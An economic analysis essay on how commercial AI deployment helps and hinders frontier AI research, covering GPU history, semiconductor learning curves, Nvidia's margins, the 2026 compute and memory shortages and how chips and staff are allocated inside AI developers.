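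In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres, or 93 percent of its revenue. The other $8.2 billion came from a division called Edge Computing, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gaming's exact share can no longer be calculated because Nvidia stopped reporting it separately in April 2026. One figure now covers gaming, professional workstations, cars and sales to other manufacturers, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*, so gaming brings in at most 7 percent of revenue.

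### The hardware lottery

Huang says in a video quoted in Heise's *Jensen Huang* that without GeForce, Nvidia's line of gaming graphics cards, "there would be no CUDA". Hooker's essay supports a broader version of this claim. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

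Deep neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out the standard training method and the main type of image-recognition network by the end of the 1980s, but most of the field took them seriously only decades later. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which were badly suited to the arithmetic. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but these projects soon ended because each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to support them.

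*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) takes the opposing view, arguing that researchers can influence chip design by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which creates a market for it. Google's first TPU, which it began designing in 2013 and was using by 2015, is a good example. But Google built it after researchers had used gaming cards to show how well deep learning worked, so the TPU doesn't prove that anyone would have built such a chip without gaming cards.

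Faster chips alone were also not enough. AlexNet needed the ImageNet photographs, which researchers published only in 2009, and it used training techniques that were still new in 2012. A fast GPU in 1995 would probably not have produced the same result. Hooker herself accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### How long the delay might have been

Without gaming cards, researchers could have waited for CPUs to catch up. The wait depends on how far ahead the cards were and how quickly ordinary computing was getting cheaper:

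delay in years = 10 × log(speed-up) ÷ log(growth per decade)

Cireşan and colleagues wrote that computing power per euro had been growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 every decade. At those rates, a 40-fold lead equals 5.3 to 8 years of progress, and Raina's full range, 13-fold to 73-fold, equals 3.7 to 9.3 years. But a graphics card adds to the price of a computer. If it raised the price by half, the 40-fold lead would shrink to 27-fold per dollar, or 4.8 to 7.1 years. CPU progress was slowing, however. At 30-fold growth per decade, CPUs would have needed nearly 11 years to make up a 40-fold lead.

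Researchers could also have used many CPUs at once. Two GTX 580s did the work of perhaps 80 to 100 ordinary processors, and many universities had clusters of that size. But each update to a network's weights depends on the one before, so the machines would have spent much of their time exchanging results. A rich company could get around this. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. The next year, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, by Coates and colleagues, described training a network of similar size on three machines with four GPUs each. Hooker counts only four GPUs in total, but by either count the network needed far less hardware than Google had used.

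Third, someone might have paid for a specialized chip. Hooker estimates that developing one takes two to three years. Google's 2012 result would probably have persuaded the company to build one, and it would then have been ready in 2014 or 2015.

Together these routes suggest a delay of two to eight years. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because by 2012 Google had the money and evidence from its own cluster. This is a rough judgement and could easily be wrong. The failed chips of the 1990s show that a good idea can go without suitable hardware for much longer. A five-year delay in 2012 would not necessarily have left today's models five years behind, because chip factories would have kept improving and progress might have been faster after a late start.

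The delay would have been shorter if games had existed but CUDA had not. Researchers were already using GPUs before CUDA, though with more difficulty, and Huang mentions OpenCL, a competing system for programming them. Nvidia's decision to pay for CUDA may therefore have saved only a year or two, while the games market saved more.

### Why AI deployment is a different kind of buyer

The games market was a large net benefit to research because researchers needed so few graphics cards that they hardly competed with gamers for them. A graduate student could buy two of the best cards available for little more than $1,000.

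Companies that deploy AI, by contrast, compete with frontier researchers for the same chips. Gamers now compete with them too. Wilson (2026), in *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang*, blames AI demand for part of the rise in graphics card prices.

Researchers also depend less on other people's spending than they did in 2009. OpenAI's research compute alone cost about $8 billion in 2025, at least 100 times Hooker's estimate for developing a chip. But the most advanced systems now cost far more to develop than the chips in her estimate. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion in its latest quarter. If the five leading developers' research uses a sixth to a quarter of the world's AI compute, and design costs are divided in proportion, other buyers pay for at least three quarters of the design work. Spending on deployment therefore helps fund chip design,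 much as spending on games once did.

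## Production volume and the cost of AI chips and memory

When companies order large numbers of chips to deploy AI, each chip can become cheaper for all buyers, including researchers. This can happen in three ways:

- Learning by doing: the longer a factory makes a product, the more faults its engineers fix, so it wastes less.
- Spreading fixed costs: a chip's design, its software and the factory cost about the same however many chips come out, so the cost per chip falls as sales grow.
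- Attracting research and competitors: a bigger market justifies spending more on the next design and gives other companies a reason to enter.

Economists have studied learning by doing the most, but new designs have probably done more to make AI computing cheaper.

### Wright's law

The usual model of learning by doing comes from Theodore Wright, who worked on aircraft production. In 1936 he proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. In symbols:

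c(Q) = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Q is cumulative output, meaning every unit made so far, and c₀ is what a unit cost when cumulative output was Q₀. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. The learning rate is the fall in cost with each doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.322, for example, the learning rate is 20 percent. A part that cost $100 would cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three.

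Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured learning rates for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 10 to 27 percent across chip types. The companies' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how buyers respond to price.

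Most of the saving came from better yields. The yield is the share of chips that work, and a factory spends as much on a faulty chip as on a good one. Early in production, as many as 90 percent of chips could be faulty, and with experience that could fall below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow cite an estimate that the yield of an early DRAM chip was about 2 percent in 1978. Four years later it was 39 percent at Japanese companies and 26 percent at American ones.

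A company learned about three times as much from making another chip as from a rival making one. But its rivals together usually made far more chips, so their output contributed more to its learning. An order placed with one supplier can therefore lower costs for another supplier's customers. Learning carried over poorly from one generation of chip to the next, with no significant benefit in five of the seven generations and only marginal evidence of one in the other two.

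Other researchers have found less learning. A 1992 study of DRAM that Irwin and Klenow mention found no significant learning effect after accounting for current output and the passage of time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports lower learning rates after accounting for companies making several products at once, and finds that learning is greatest early in a chip's life. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields rather than to volume itself. If so, large orders help mainly by justifying spending on that work.

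### Volume and the passage of time

A chip may get cheaper because factories have made many of them, or because technology improves every year regardless. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two explanations using data on 62 products, from beer to transistors. It fitted formulas to the early years of data and checked how well they predicted later costs. Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly ahead, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

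The results are so close because output tends to grow exponentially. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative output grows at a steady rate g:

cost = A × e^(−mt)

cumulative output = B × e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time and putting the result into the first gives:

cost = constant × (cumulative output)^(−m/g)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, the data will fit Wright's law with exponent b = m/g, even if output has no effect on cost. AI chips fit this pattern well. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. This gives b = ln 1.49 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.36, a learning rate of 22 percent, meaning that cost falls by 22 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. That is close to the figure for DRAM, but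 the calculation would give the same number if chips had improved for reasons unrelated to volume.

Adding a time trend to the formula doesn't solve the problem, because time and the logarithm of output are almost perfectly correlated. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula with both and dropped it because its predictions were erratic. Falling prices can also increase output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

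Studying war production helps avoid both difficulties. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military output in the Second World War, when orders depended more on battles than on prices and did not grow exponentially. For example, Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but labour hours per car kept falling.

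The table gives the learning rates that their estimates imply, before and after allowing for a steady improvement over time.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of over 500 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. So volume lowered costs, but a learning rate estimated without allowing for time can overstate the effect of volume by about three quarters. The result for contract prices is weaker than the other two because the effect of experience was not statistically significant after allowing for time. Wartime factories also made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas chip companies replace their designs every year or two.

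### What deployment's share of output is worth

Suppose deployment accounts for 80 percent of all the AI chips made so far. Cumulative output is then five times what it would be without deployment. At a 20 percent learning rate:

cost with deployment ÷ cost without it = 5^(−0.322) ≈ 0.60

Chips cost 40 percent less to make, and if prices fall by the same percentage, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much computing power. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The gain equals about two years of progress at that rate, or 1.3 years at the recent rate of 49 percent.

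| Deployment's share of output | Learning rate | Fall in cost | Compute per dollar | Years of progress at 30% a year | Years at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 1.11× | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.25× | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 22% | 1.28× | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 1.68× | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 28% | 53% | 2.14× | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 2.10× | 2.8 | 1.9 |

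The highest learning rate, 28 percent, came from simple comparisons of price and output, and people in the chip industry often quoted it in the 1970s and 1980s. If half of the apparent learning at a 20 percent rate is due to time, the remaining rate is a little over 10 percent, and deployment is worth about one year. That estimate may be too low, because Irwin and Klenow did allow for a trend over time.

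The 80 percent share is reasonable but probably a little high. Frontier research uses perhaps a sixth to a quarter of the world's AI compute, which leaves 75 to 83 percent for everything else, including research at smaller companies. The example also assumes that research purchases would be the same without deployment. Researchers would have less money without customers, but including that loss here would count it twice, because it is already part of the revenue channel.

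Progress also depends on what a researcher needs the chip to do. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that arithmetic speed per dollar rose by 41 percent a year for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, and by 31 percent for 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's own figures, which compare 16-bit arithmetic on old chips with 4-bit arithmetic on new ones, suggest almost twice the progress in speed. Memory capacity per dollar rose by only 9 to 11 percent a year, and bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, by 5 to 8 percent.

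Bandwidth usually limits how fast a model can generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. A 1.7-fold gain in bandwidth per dollar would equal about seven years of progress, even at the top of that range. But such slow improvement is also a reason to doubt that the price of memory bandwidth has followed a 20 percent learning curve.

### Memory, packaging and logic

An AI accelerator has several expensive parts, and AI accounts for a large share of demand for only some of them. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacks of DRAM dies that sit beside the logic dies, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the logic dies and does nearly all the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

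Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into dies) in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. But almost all HBM and advanced packaging goes into AI chips. So if 80 percent of AI chips are used for deployment, deployment accounts for about 80 percent of HBM and advanced packaging but only about 9 percent of leading-edge logic wafers.

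The table applies the 20 percent learning rate to each part separately. Its cost shares come from Epoch AI and cover the last quarter of 2025.

| Part | Share of component cost | Deployment's share of output | Saving from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 63% | About 80% | 40% |
| Packaging | 15% | About 80% | 40% |
| Logic | 13% | About 9% | 3% |
| Other parts | 10% | Unknown | None assumed |

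These shares are based on what chips cost now, with AI deployment. Without deployment, parts that cost $100 today would have cost about $152, so deployment has cut the cost of the whole chip by about 34 percent, not far below 40 percent. Logic would have become cheap even without AI, but it is a small part of the chip's cost. AI's share of leading-edge logic should grow, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a newer process.

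Future learning could be slower because yields have less room to improve. Raising a yield from 2 to 39 percent gives almost 20 times as many good chips per wafer. Epoch AI estimates that 40 to 70 percent of the logic dies for Nvidia's B200 work, with 60 percent most likely. At 60 percent, even a perfect yield would give only 1.7 times as many.

Improving packaging yield may save more than improving die yield, because a faulty package ruins the dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI puts packaging yield at 65 to 95 percent. If the working dies for one B200 cost $900 and its memory costs $2,900, the dies and memory together cost $5,850 per good chip at a packaging yield of 65 percent and $4,000 at 95 percent. The difference is almost 30 percent of the total manufacturing cost. Raising die yield from the bottom to the top of its range would save less than a third as much.

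In HBM too, each added layer raises the risk of a defect, according to Wing VC's *The AI Memory Stack*, an investor's account of the industry. If each layer succeeds 97 percent of the time, 69 percent of twelve-die stacks work. Raising the success rate per layer to 99 percent would increase that share to 89 percent, yielding over a quarter more usable memory from the same materials.

Suppliers of both parts are gaining experience quickly. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and expects it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity grows steadily between those dates, TSMC will package about as many wafers in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 combined. That would nearly double its cumulative output, so a 20 percent learning rate would cut packaging costs by almost a fifth. But packaging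 is only 15 percent of component cost, so the whole chip would become 3 percent cheaper to make.

Revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Memory's share of component cost also rose, from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, mainly because designers put more memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200.

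### New designs and the research that pays for them

Learning by doing makes a given product cheaper, but the leading AI chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys 37 times as much performance. Most of that improvement came from redesigning the chip.

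Price-performance has improved in jumps for the same reason. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2024) reported in *Nvidia's Christmas Present* that Nvidia was releasing the GB300 and B300 only six months after the GB200 and B200. A new design could restart the learning curve, as new generations of DRAM often did. But the B200 and B300 are made with the same family of manufacturing processes, so TSMC's experience with the logic should carry over. Rubin uses a newer process, which may require more relearning.

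Short cycles also affect the 80 percent assumption. If frontier developers get the first chips of each generation, research could account for half of early output. Deployment would then only double the total, which would lower the cost of those chips by 20 percent instead of 40. The larger saving would come later, when those developers were already waiting for the next design.

Frequent new designs make it more important to spread fixed costs over many chips. Huang put the research and development cost of Blackwell at about $10 billion. Nvidia may have shipped about 5 million of the chips in the period Epoch AI studied, so development would add about $2,000 to the cost of each. If Nvidia had sold a fifth as many, it would add $10,000. That $8,000 increase is more than the cost of manufacturing a B200, which is about $6,400 according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce,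 with memory accounting for half*. Fixed costs may therefore matter more than learning by doing, although Nvidia would probably have chosen a cheaper design for a market that small.

Memory makers face the same pressure. Siebert and Zulehner base their model of the DRAM industry on the fact that a company must recover its research spending on each new generation to survive. Factories are another fixed cost, and AI companies may now pay for some of them directly. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have offered to fund new production lines at SK Hynix and the machines for them.

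Nvidia's accounts show that sales spread its fixed costs and pay for more research. Research and development made up $12.9 billion of its $16.4 billion in operating expenses in the year to January 2025.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Operating expenses | Expenses per $100 of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $12.20 | 74.6% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $10.20 | 73.4% |
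| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $8.70 | 75.0% |

Nvidia's operating expenses nearly doubled in under two years but fell by more than a quarter relative to sales. In the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, the company returned $37 billion to shareholders instead of spending it on new designs, more than twice its operating expenses in that time (Nvidia, 2025).

Research budgets at its suppliers are smaller and harder to connect to AI. TSMC spent about $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024, and Micron spent about $3.8 billion in the year to August 2025, according to their annual reports. TSMC's research also serves phone makers, and Micron's also covers ordinary memory and storage.

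It isn't clear that larger budgets have sped up progress. The 37-fold gain between the P100 and the GB300 averages about 49 percent a year over nine years, the same rate that Epoch AI finds for 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's annual operating expenses were about $2.1 billion when it launched the P100, and it now spends more than four times that in a quarter. Improvements may have become harder to find, in which case the extra money kept progress from slowing. Chips also take years to develop, so the results of the latest spending may not have reached the market yet.

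### How much of the saving reaches buyers

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 at about 80 percent, which implies that a chip costing $6,400 to make sells for about $32,000. That is within the $30,000 to $40,000 range that Huang gave for a Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the margin is so large, the effect of production volume on researchers depends heavily on how Nvidia sets its prices.

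Suppose deployment lowered the B200's manufacturing cost by 40 percent, from $10,700 to $6,400. If Nvidia always charged a fixed multiple of its cost, the price would also fall by 40 percent, and a dollar would buy 1.7 times as much computing power. If Nvidia passed on only the $4,300 it saved, the price would fall by 12 percent, from $36,300 to $32,000, and a dollar would buy 1.13 times as much. That smaller gain equals about half a year of progress at 30 percent a year. If customers would buy every chip at the old price, Nvidia could keep the whole saving.

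The H100 provides a rough check. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 0.9 million H100s and H200s in 2023 and nearly 4.3 million in total by the end of 2025. A 20 percent learning rate would have cut their cost by about 40 percent. The estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, a drop of about 19 percent after inflation, so buyers may have received around half of the saving, though the H200 has more memory, which raised its cost. Part of the price cut was probably a response to newer chips.

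Demand from deployment has also allowed Nvidia to charge more. Its gross margin was about 65 percent in the year to January 2022, before the AI boom, and it reported 75 percent for the quarter that ended in July 2026. A product sells for 2.9 times its cost at a 65 percent margin and 4 times its cost at a 75 percent margin. If deployment caused both the higher margin and a 40 percent fall in cost, prices would be only 16 percent lower. The comparison is imperfect because gaming cards usually have lower margins, and Nvidia sold far more of them in 2022.

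Memory makers can keep some of the saving instead of passing it on to Nvidia. When SK Hynix improves its yields, Nvidia's costs fall only if SK Hynix lowers its price, and it has little reason to do so while its HBM is sold out.

Competition should eventually push margins down, but Nvidia's has hardly changed. In 2017 its best data-centre GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, but in 2025 AMD's was 12 percent faster on paper. Nvidia still leads in sales, partly because many programs depend on CUDA.

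Cheaper chips also reduce only part of the cost of computing. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If servers became 40 percent cheaper and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall by 24 percent, and a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much computing power. If servers became 16 percent cheaper, a dollar would buy only 1.11 times as much.

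A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners and what Nvidia's customers pay. The difference is mostly margin, and Nvidia's GB200 would provide more performance per dollar than the TPU if it also sold for roughly what it cost to make. Google DeepMind's researchers can therefore benefit from cheaper manufacturing almost immediately, while OpenAI, which has relied mostly on Nvidia's chips, has to wait for Nvidia to lower its prices or offer a better chip for the money.

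## How deployment competes with research for chips, money and staff

Large orders may make AI chips and memory cheaper over several years, but in 2026 they made both more expensive because suppliers couldn't keep up with demand. Researchers had to pay the higher prices too. Deployment could slow frontier progress by raising these prices, and also by taking chips and staff time that a developer's own researchers could use.

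### Rental prices in 2026

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a 38 percent rise, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In May, Epoch AI put the year's rise in GPU-hour prices at about 30 percent. Even buyers with money could not always get chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

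Chip rental prices were still high in the autumn. On Nvidia's November earnings call, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing leases on H100-era chips at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Kress was probably quoting the most striking cases. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

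A fixed research budget buys 28 percent fewer hours at $2.35 an hour than at $1.70. But frontier budgets were growing fast. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which would have bought about 2.2 times as much computing even if every hour had cost 38 percent more. The price increase probably affected large AI developers less than this, because they rent mainly on four- or five-year contracts. Smaller developers and start-ups are more common in the market for shorter contracts, so they bear more of the increase.

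Dina reports that Anthropic got about half its compute in the third quarter, $5 billion worth, through expensive short-term contracts, which reduced its margins. If these contracts cost 50 percent more than multi-year ones, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra that quarter. But its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, while its total compute bill rose by $4.3 billion. The added revenue from customers therefore more than covered the extra cost of a shortage that their demand had helped to cause.

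Deployment also accounts for only part of the price rise. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes, but both buy chips for research as well as for customers. SemiAnalysis lists AI developers' new funding among the causes, along with demand for coding agents and for generated images and video. Some of the demand for inference comes from developers' own researchers using coding agents.

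### Memory and servers

Memory prices rose much faster than rents. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM, LPDDR5 and DDR5, were heading towards four and five times their levels a year earlier, respectively. Server manufacturers worried about their margins and raised the price of AI servers by much more than the parts' cost had risen. Some cloud companies then decided that new clusters would no longer earn enough, and delayed or cancelled them.

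The rush for memory temporarily reduced the number of working chips, which is a stronger objection to deployment than the price rise alone. If customers only bid up the price of a fixed number of chips, somebody still uses them.

The largest buyers protected themselves by ordering years ahead. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of multi-year memory orders. These orders leave less memory for other buyers at first, but they give memory makers a reason to build new production lines.

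### How long new supply takes

A new chip plant takes roughly three years to build and bring into production. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took from April 2022 to December 2024. Memory plants can be somewhat quicker. SK Hynix started work on an HBM plant in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2024 and planned to finish the building in November 2025, before installing and testing the machines. Manufacturers can also add machines to existing plants, but unexpected new customers in 2026 will have little effect on the number of new plants operating before about 2028.

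Companies also need somewhere to run their chips. Asked how Nvidia allocates scarce chips, Kress said that it charges customers the same prices and checks whether they will have land, power and buildings ready when the equipment arrives. Installation is getting faster, though. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

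Over a longer period, supply has grown a lot. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose by 110 percent in the year to October 2026, although some of that came from higher prices. The company expects total revenue to grow by about 75 percent in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of 2027, and Kress said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

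The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, it grows by 38 percent in about three and a half months, so a single 38 percent price rise would set back a researcher whose purchases grew at the same pace by only a few months. But there was another GPU shortage in 2023 and 2024, and if demand keeps exceeding forecasts, researchers could pay shortage prices for years even while supply expands rapidly.

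### What an hour on a chip is worth

The opportunity cost of a chip-hour is the value of its best alternative use. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, pays $2 for an hour on an H100, and customers would pay $5 for what the chip could do in that hour. Using the hour for an experiment costs Alder $5 in lost sales. If no customers are waiting, the experiment costs only the $2, which Alder may have to pay anyway.

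Serving customers also has an opportunity cost, because Alder's researchers lose an hour of chip time. Alder can replace that hour later by spending $2 of the $5 in revenue, or 40 percent, on another one. If rents rise by 38 percent, the replacement costs $2.76, or 55 percent of the revenue. When cloud companies have nothing left to rent, the researchers have to wait, however much of the revenue Alder is willing to spend.

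In 2026, Anthropic seems to have been limited more by chips than by money. It had spent little of the money it had raised, yet Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has contracted for. When chips are scarcer than money, revenue helps research less, and using a chip to serve customers sets research back more.

Managers have a strong financial reason to favour customers over research. In an illustration by Nvidia's Kress, a one-gigawatt data centre earns nearly $50 billion a year, so a month-long training run that filled it would mean giving up about $4.2 billion in sales. Kress had a reason to choose a high figure because Nvidia sells the equipment. OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt in 2025. If only half its capacity served customers, that half earned about $20 billion per gigawatt, and the same training run would mean giving up about $1.7 billion. Both monthly estimates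 assume there is enough customer demand to fill the data centre.

### Rationing inside the companies

Serving customers can take chips away from research, as happened at OpenAI in March 2025, when its new image generator attracted far more users than the company had planned for. Altman later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed down other features to cope. Brockman said in an interview that autumn that senior leaders decide how to divide GPUs between research and products, and described the process as "pain and suffering".

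Capacity shortages have also restricted what customers can use. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models than the ones it offered but lacked the capacity to serve them. Anthropic later limited how much its customers could use Claude during peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's limits came from poor forecasting and caution about money, not from an effort to protect research. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times report that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had planned for the company to grow about tenfold in 2026 and then found it growing at a rate that could reach 80-fold. Amodei has also indicated that he would accept losing some customers for a while to avoid buying too much compute. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training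 around peak hours to reduce costs, which also makes room for customers. A delay of a few hours matters much less to an experiment than to a customer, so this probably does little harm to research.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its researchers kept a large share of the chips during the shortage. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes similarly expects Anthropic to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute if new data centres are late.

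### Chips that developers rent to one another

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceX's AI division, xAI, had used to train its Grok models. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise usage limits for some Claude Code subscribers, so an entire data centre appears to have moved from research to deployment.

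The loss to research was probably much smaller than the number of chips suggests. Parekh cites a report that utilisation during training at Colossus 1 was only 11 percent, compared with over 40 percent at other developers. If the report is right, xAI was getting about as much training from 300,000 H100-equivalents as its rivals would have got from 83,000. A chip can be busy all day at 11 percent of its peak speed, so the low figure does not necessarily mean there was spare capacity, although Parekh interprets it that way.

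SpaceX also received a very good price. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire compute bill for 2025. If the fee covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, 2.4 times the March price of a one-year H100 contract. The true multiple should be lower because the fee also covers part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby. SemiAnalysis analysts, as reported by 许, estimated it at three to four times the market price. The rent could help pay for xAI's planned expansion of Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of Colossus 1, in which case xAI would give up research compute now to have more later.

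Anthropic has since signed a second agreement with SpaceX. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all of Anthropic's compute cost in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX can end either agreement with 90 days' notice, but it can't give notice on the first until January 2027 or on the second until March. If SpaceX took the chips back before Anthropic's long-term capacity was ready, Anthropic would have to make deep cuts to its research, its service to customers, or both.

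Google may have hurt its own research by renting out too many chips. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, who ranked Google fifth among AI developers, argued that it had no right to recall TPUs it had leased out long-term. They blamed the resulting shortage for the departure of leading researchers from Google DeepMind, though they also cited strategic mistakes.

Even if the analysts are right about Google, frontier research as a whole may not have lost much. Anthropic is one of the largest users of Google's chips and has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google hosting, according to Sacra. It had stronger coding agents than Google in 2026 and reportedly used most of its compute for research. Some of the chips that Google's researchers couldn't use therefore probably went to researchers at a company closer to the frontier.

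### Would the chips exist without customers?

The main reply to these points is that much of the capacity exists because of customers. Suppose a cloud company installs 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for serving and 40,000 for research. If it would have installed only 50,000 without customers, all for research, then serving leaves researchers with 10,000 fewer chips, not 60,000 fewer. If it would have installed only 30,000, researchers have 10,000 more chips than they would have had without customers.

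The way companies finance and allocate chips supports this reply. SemiAnalysis explains that specialised cloud companies use long contracts with AI developers to borrow money for new clusters, and that developers sign these contracts partly to serve growing demand. Before shipping chips to a cloud company with a weak credit rating, Nvidia checks whether the company already has customers for its computing power. Kress also said that, before raising its growth forecast, Nvidia considered how long end users' demand would last.

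However, the reply is much stronger for expected customers than for unexpected ones. A developer that foresees tenfold growth can order chips in advance, and its suppliers can expand to produce them. If growth approaches 80-fold instead, the extra customers need chips already built for another purpose. Anthropic met some of that demand with a data centre built to train Grok. Over time, unexpected customers should also lead to more construction, but researchers can lose chips in the meantime.

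### Researchers and product work

Staff are harder to count than chips, and no leading developer publishes how many people it has moved from research to products. The most direct evidence is a February 2026 Financial Times report, in which ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental research to improving the models behind ChatGPT. The report linked several departures to this shift, including that of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research.

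OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected that description and said long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. His claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that research of every kind took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, unless the split had since changed or Chen was counting differently. But the employees' complaint was partly about which research OpenAI chose to do. Work on better language models can advance the frontier even when its immediate purpose is to improve ChatGPT. Frontier progress would suffer later if the neglected experiments would have led to something more important.

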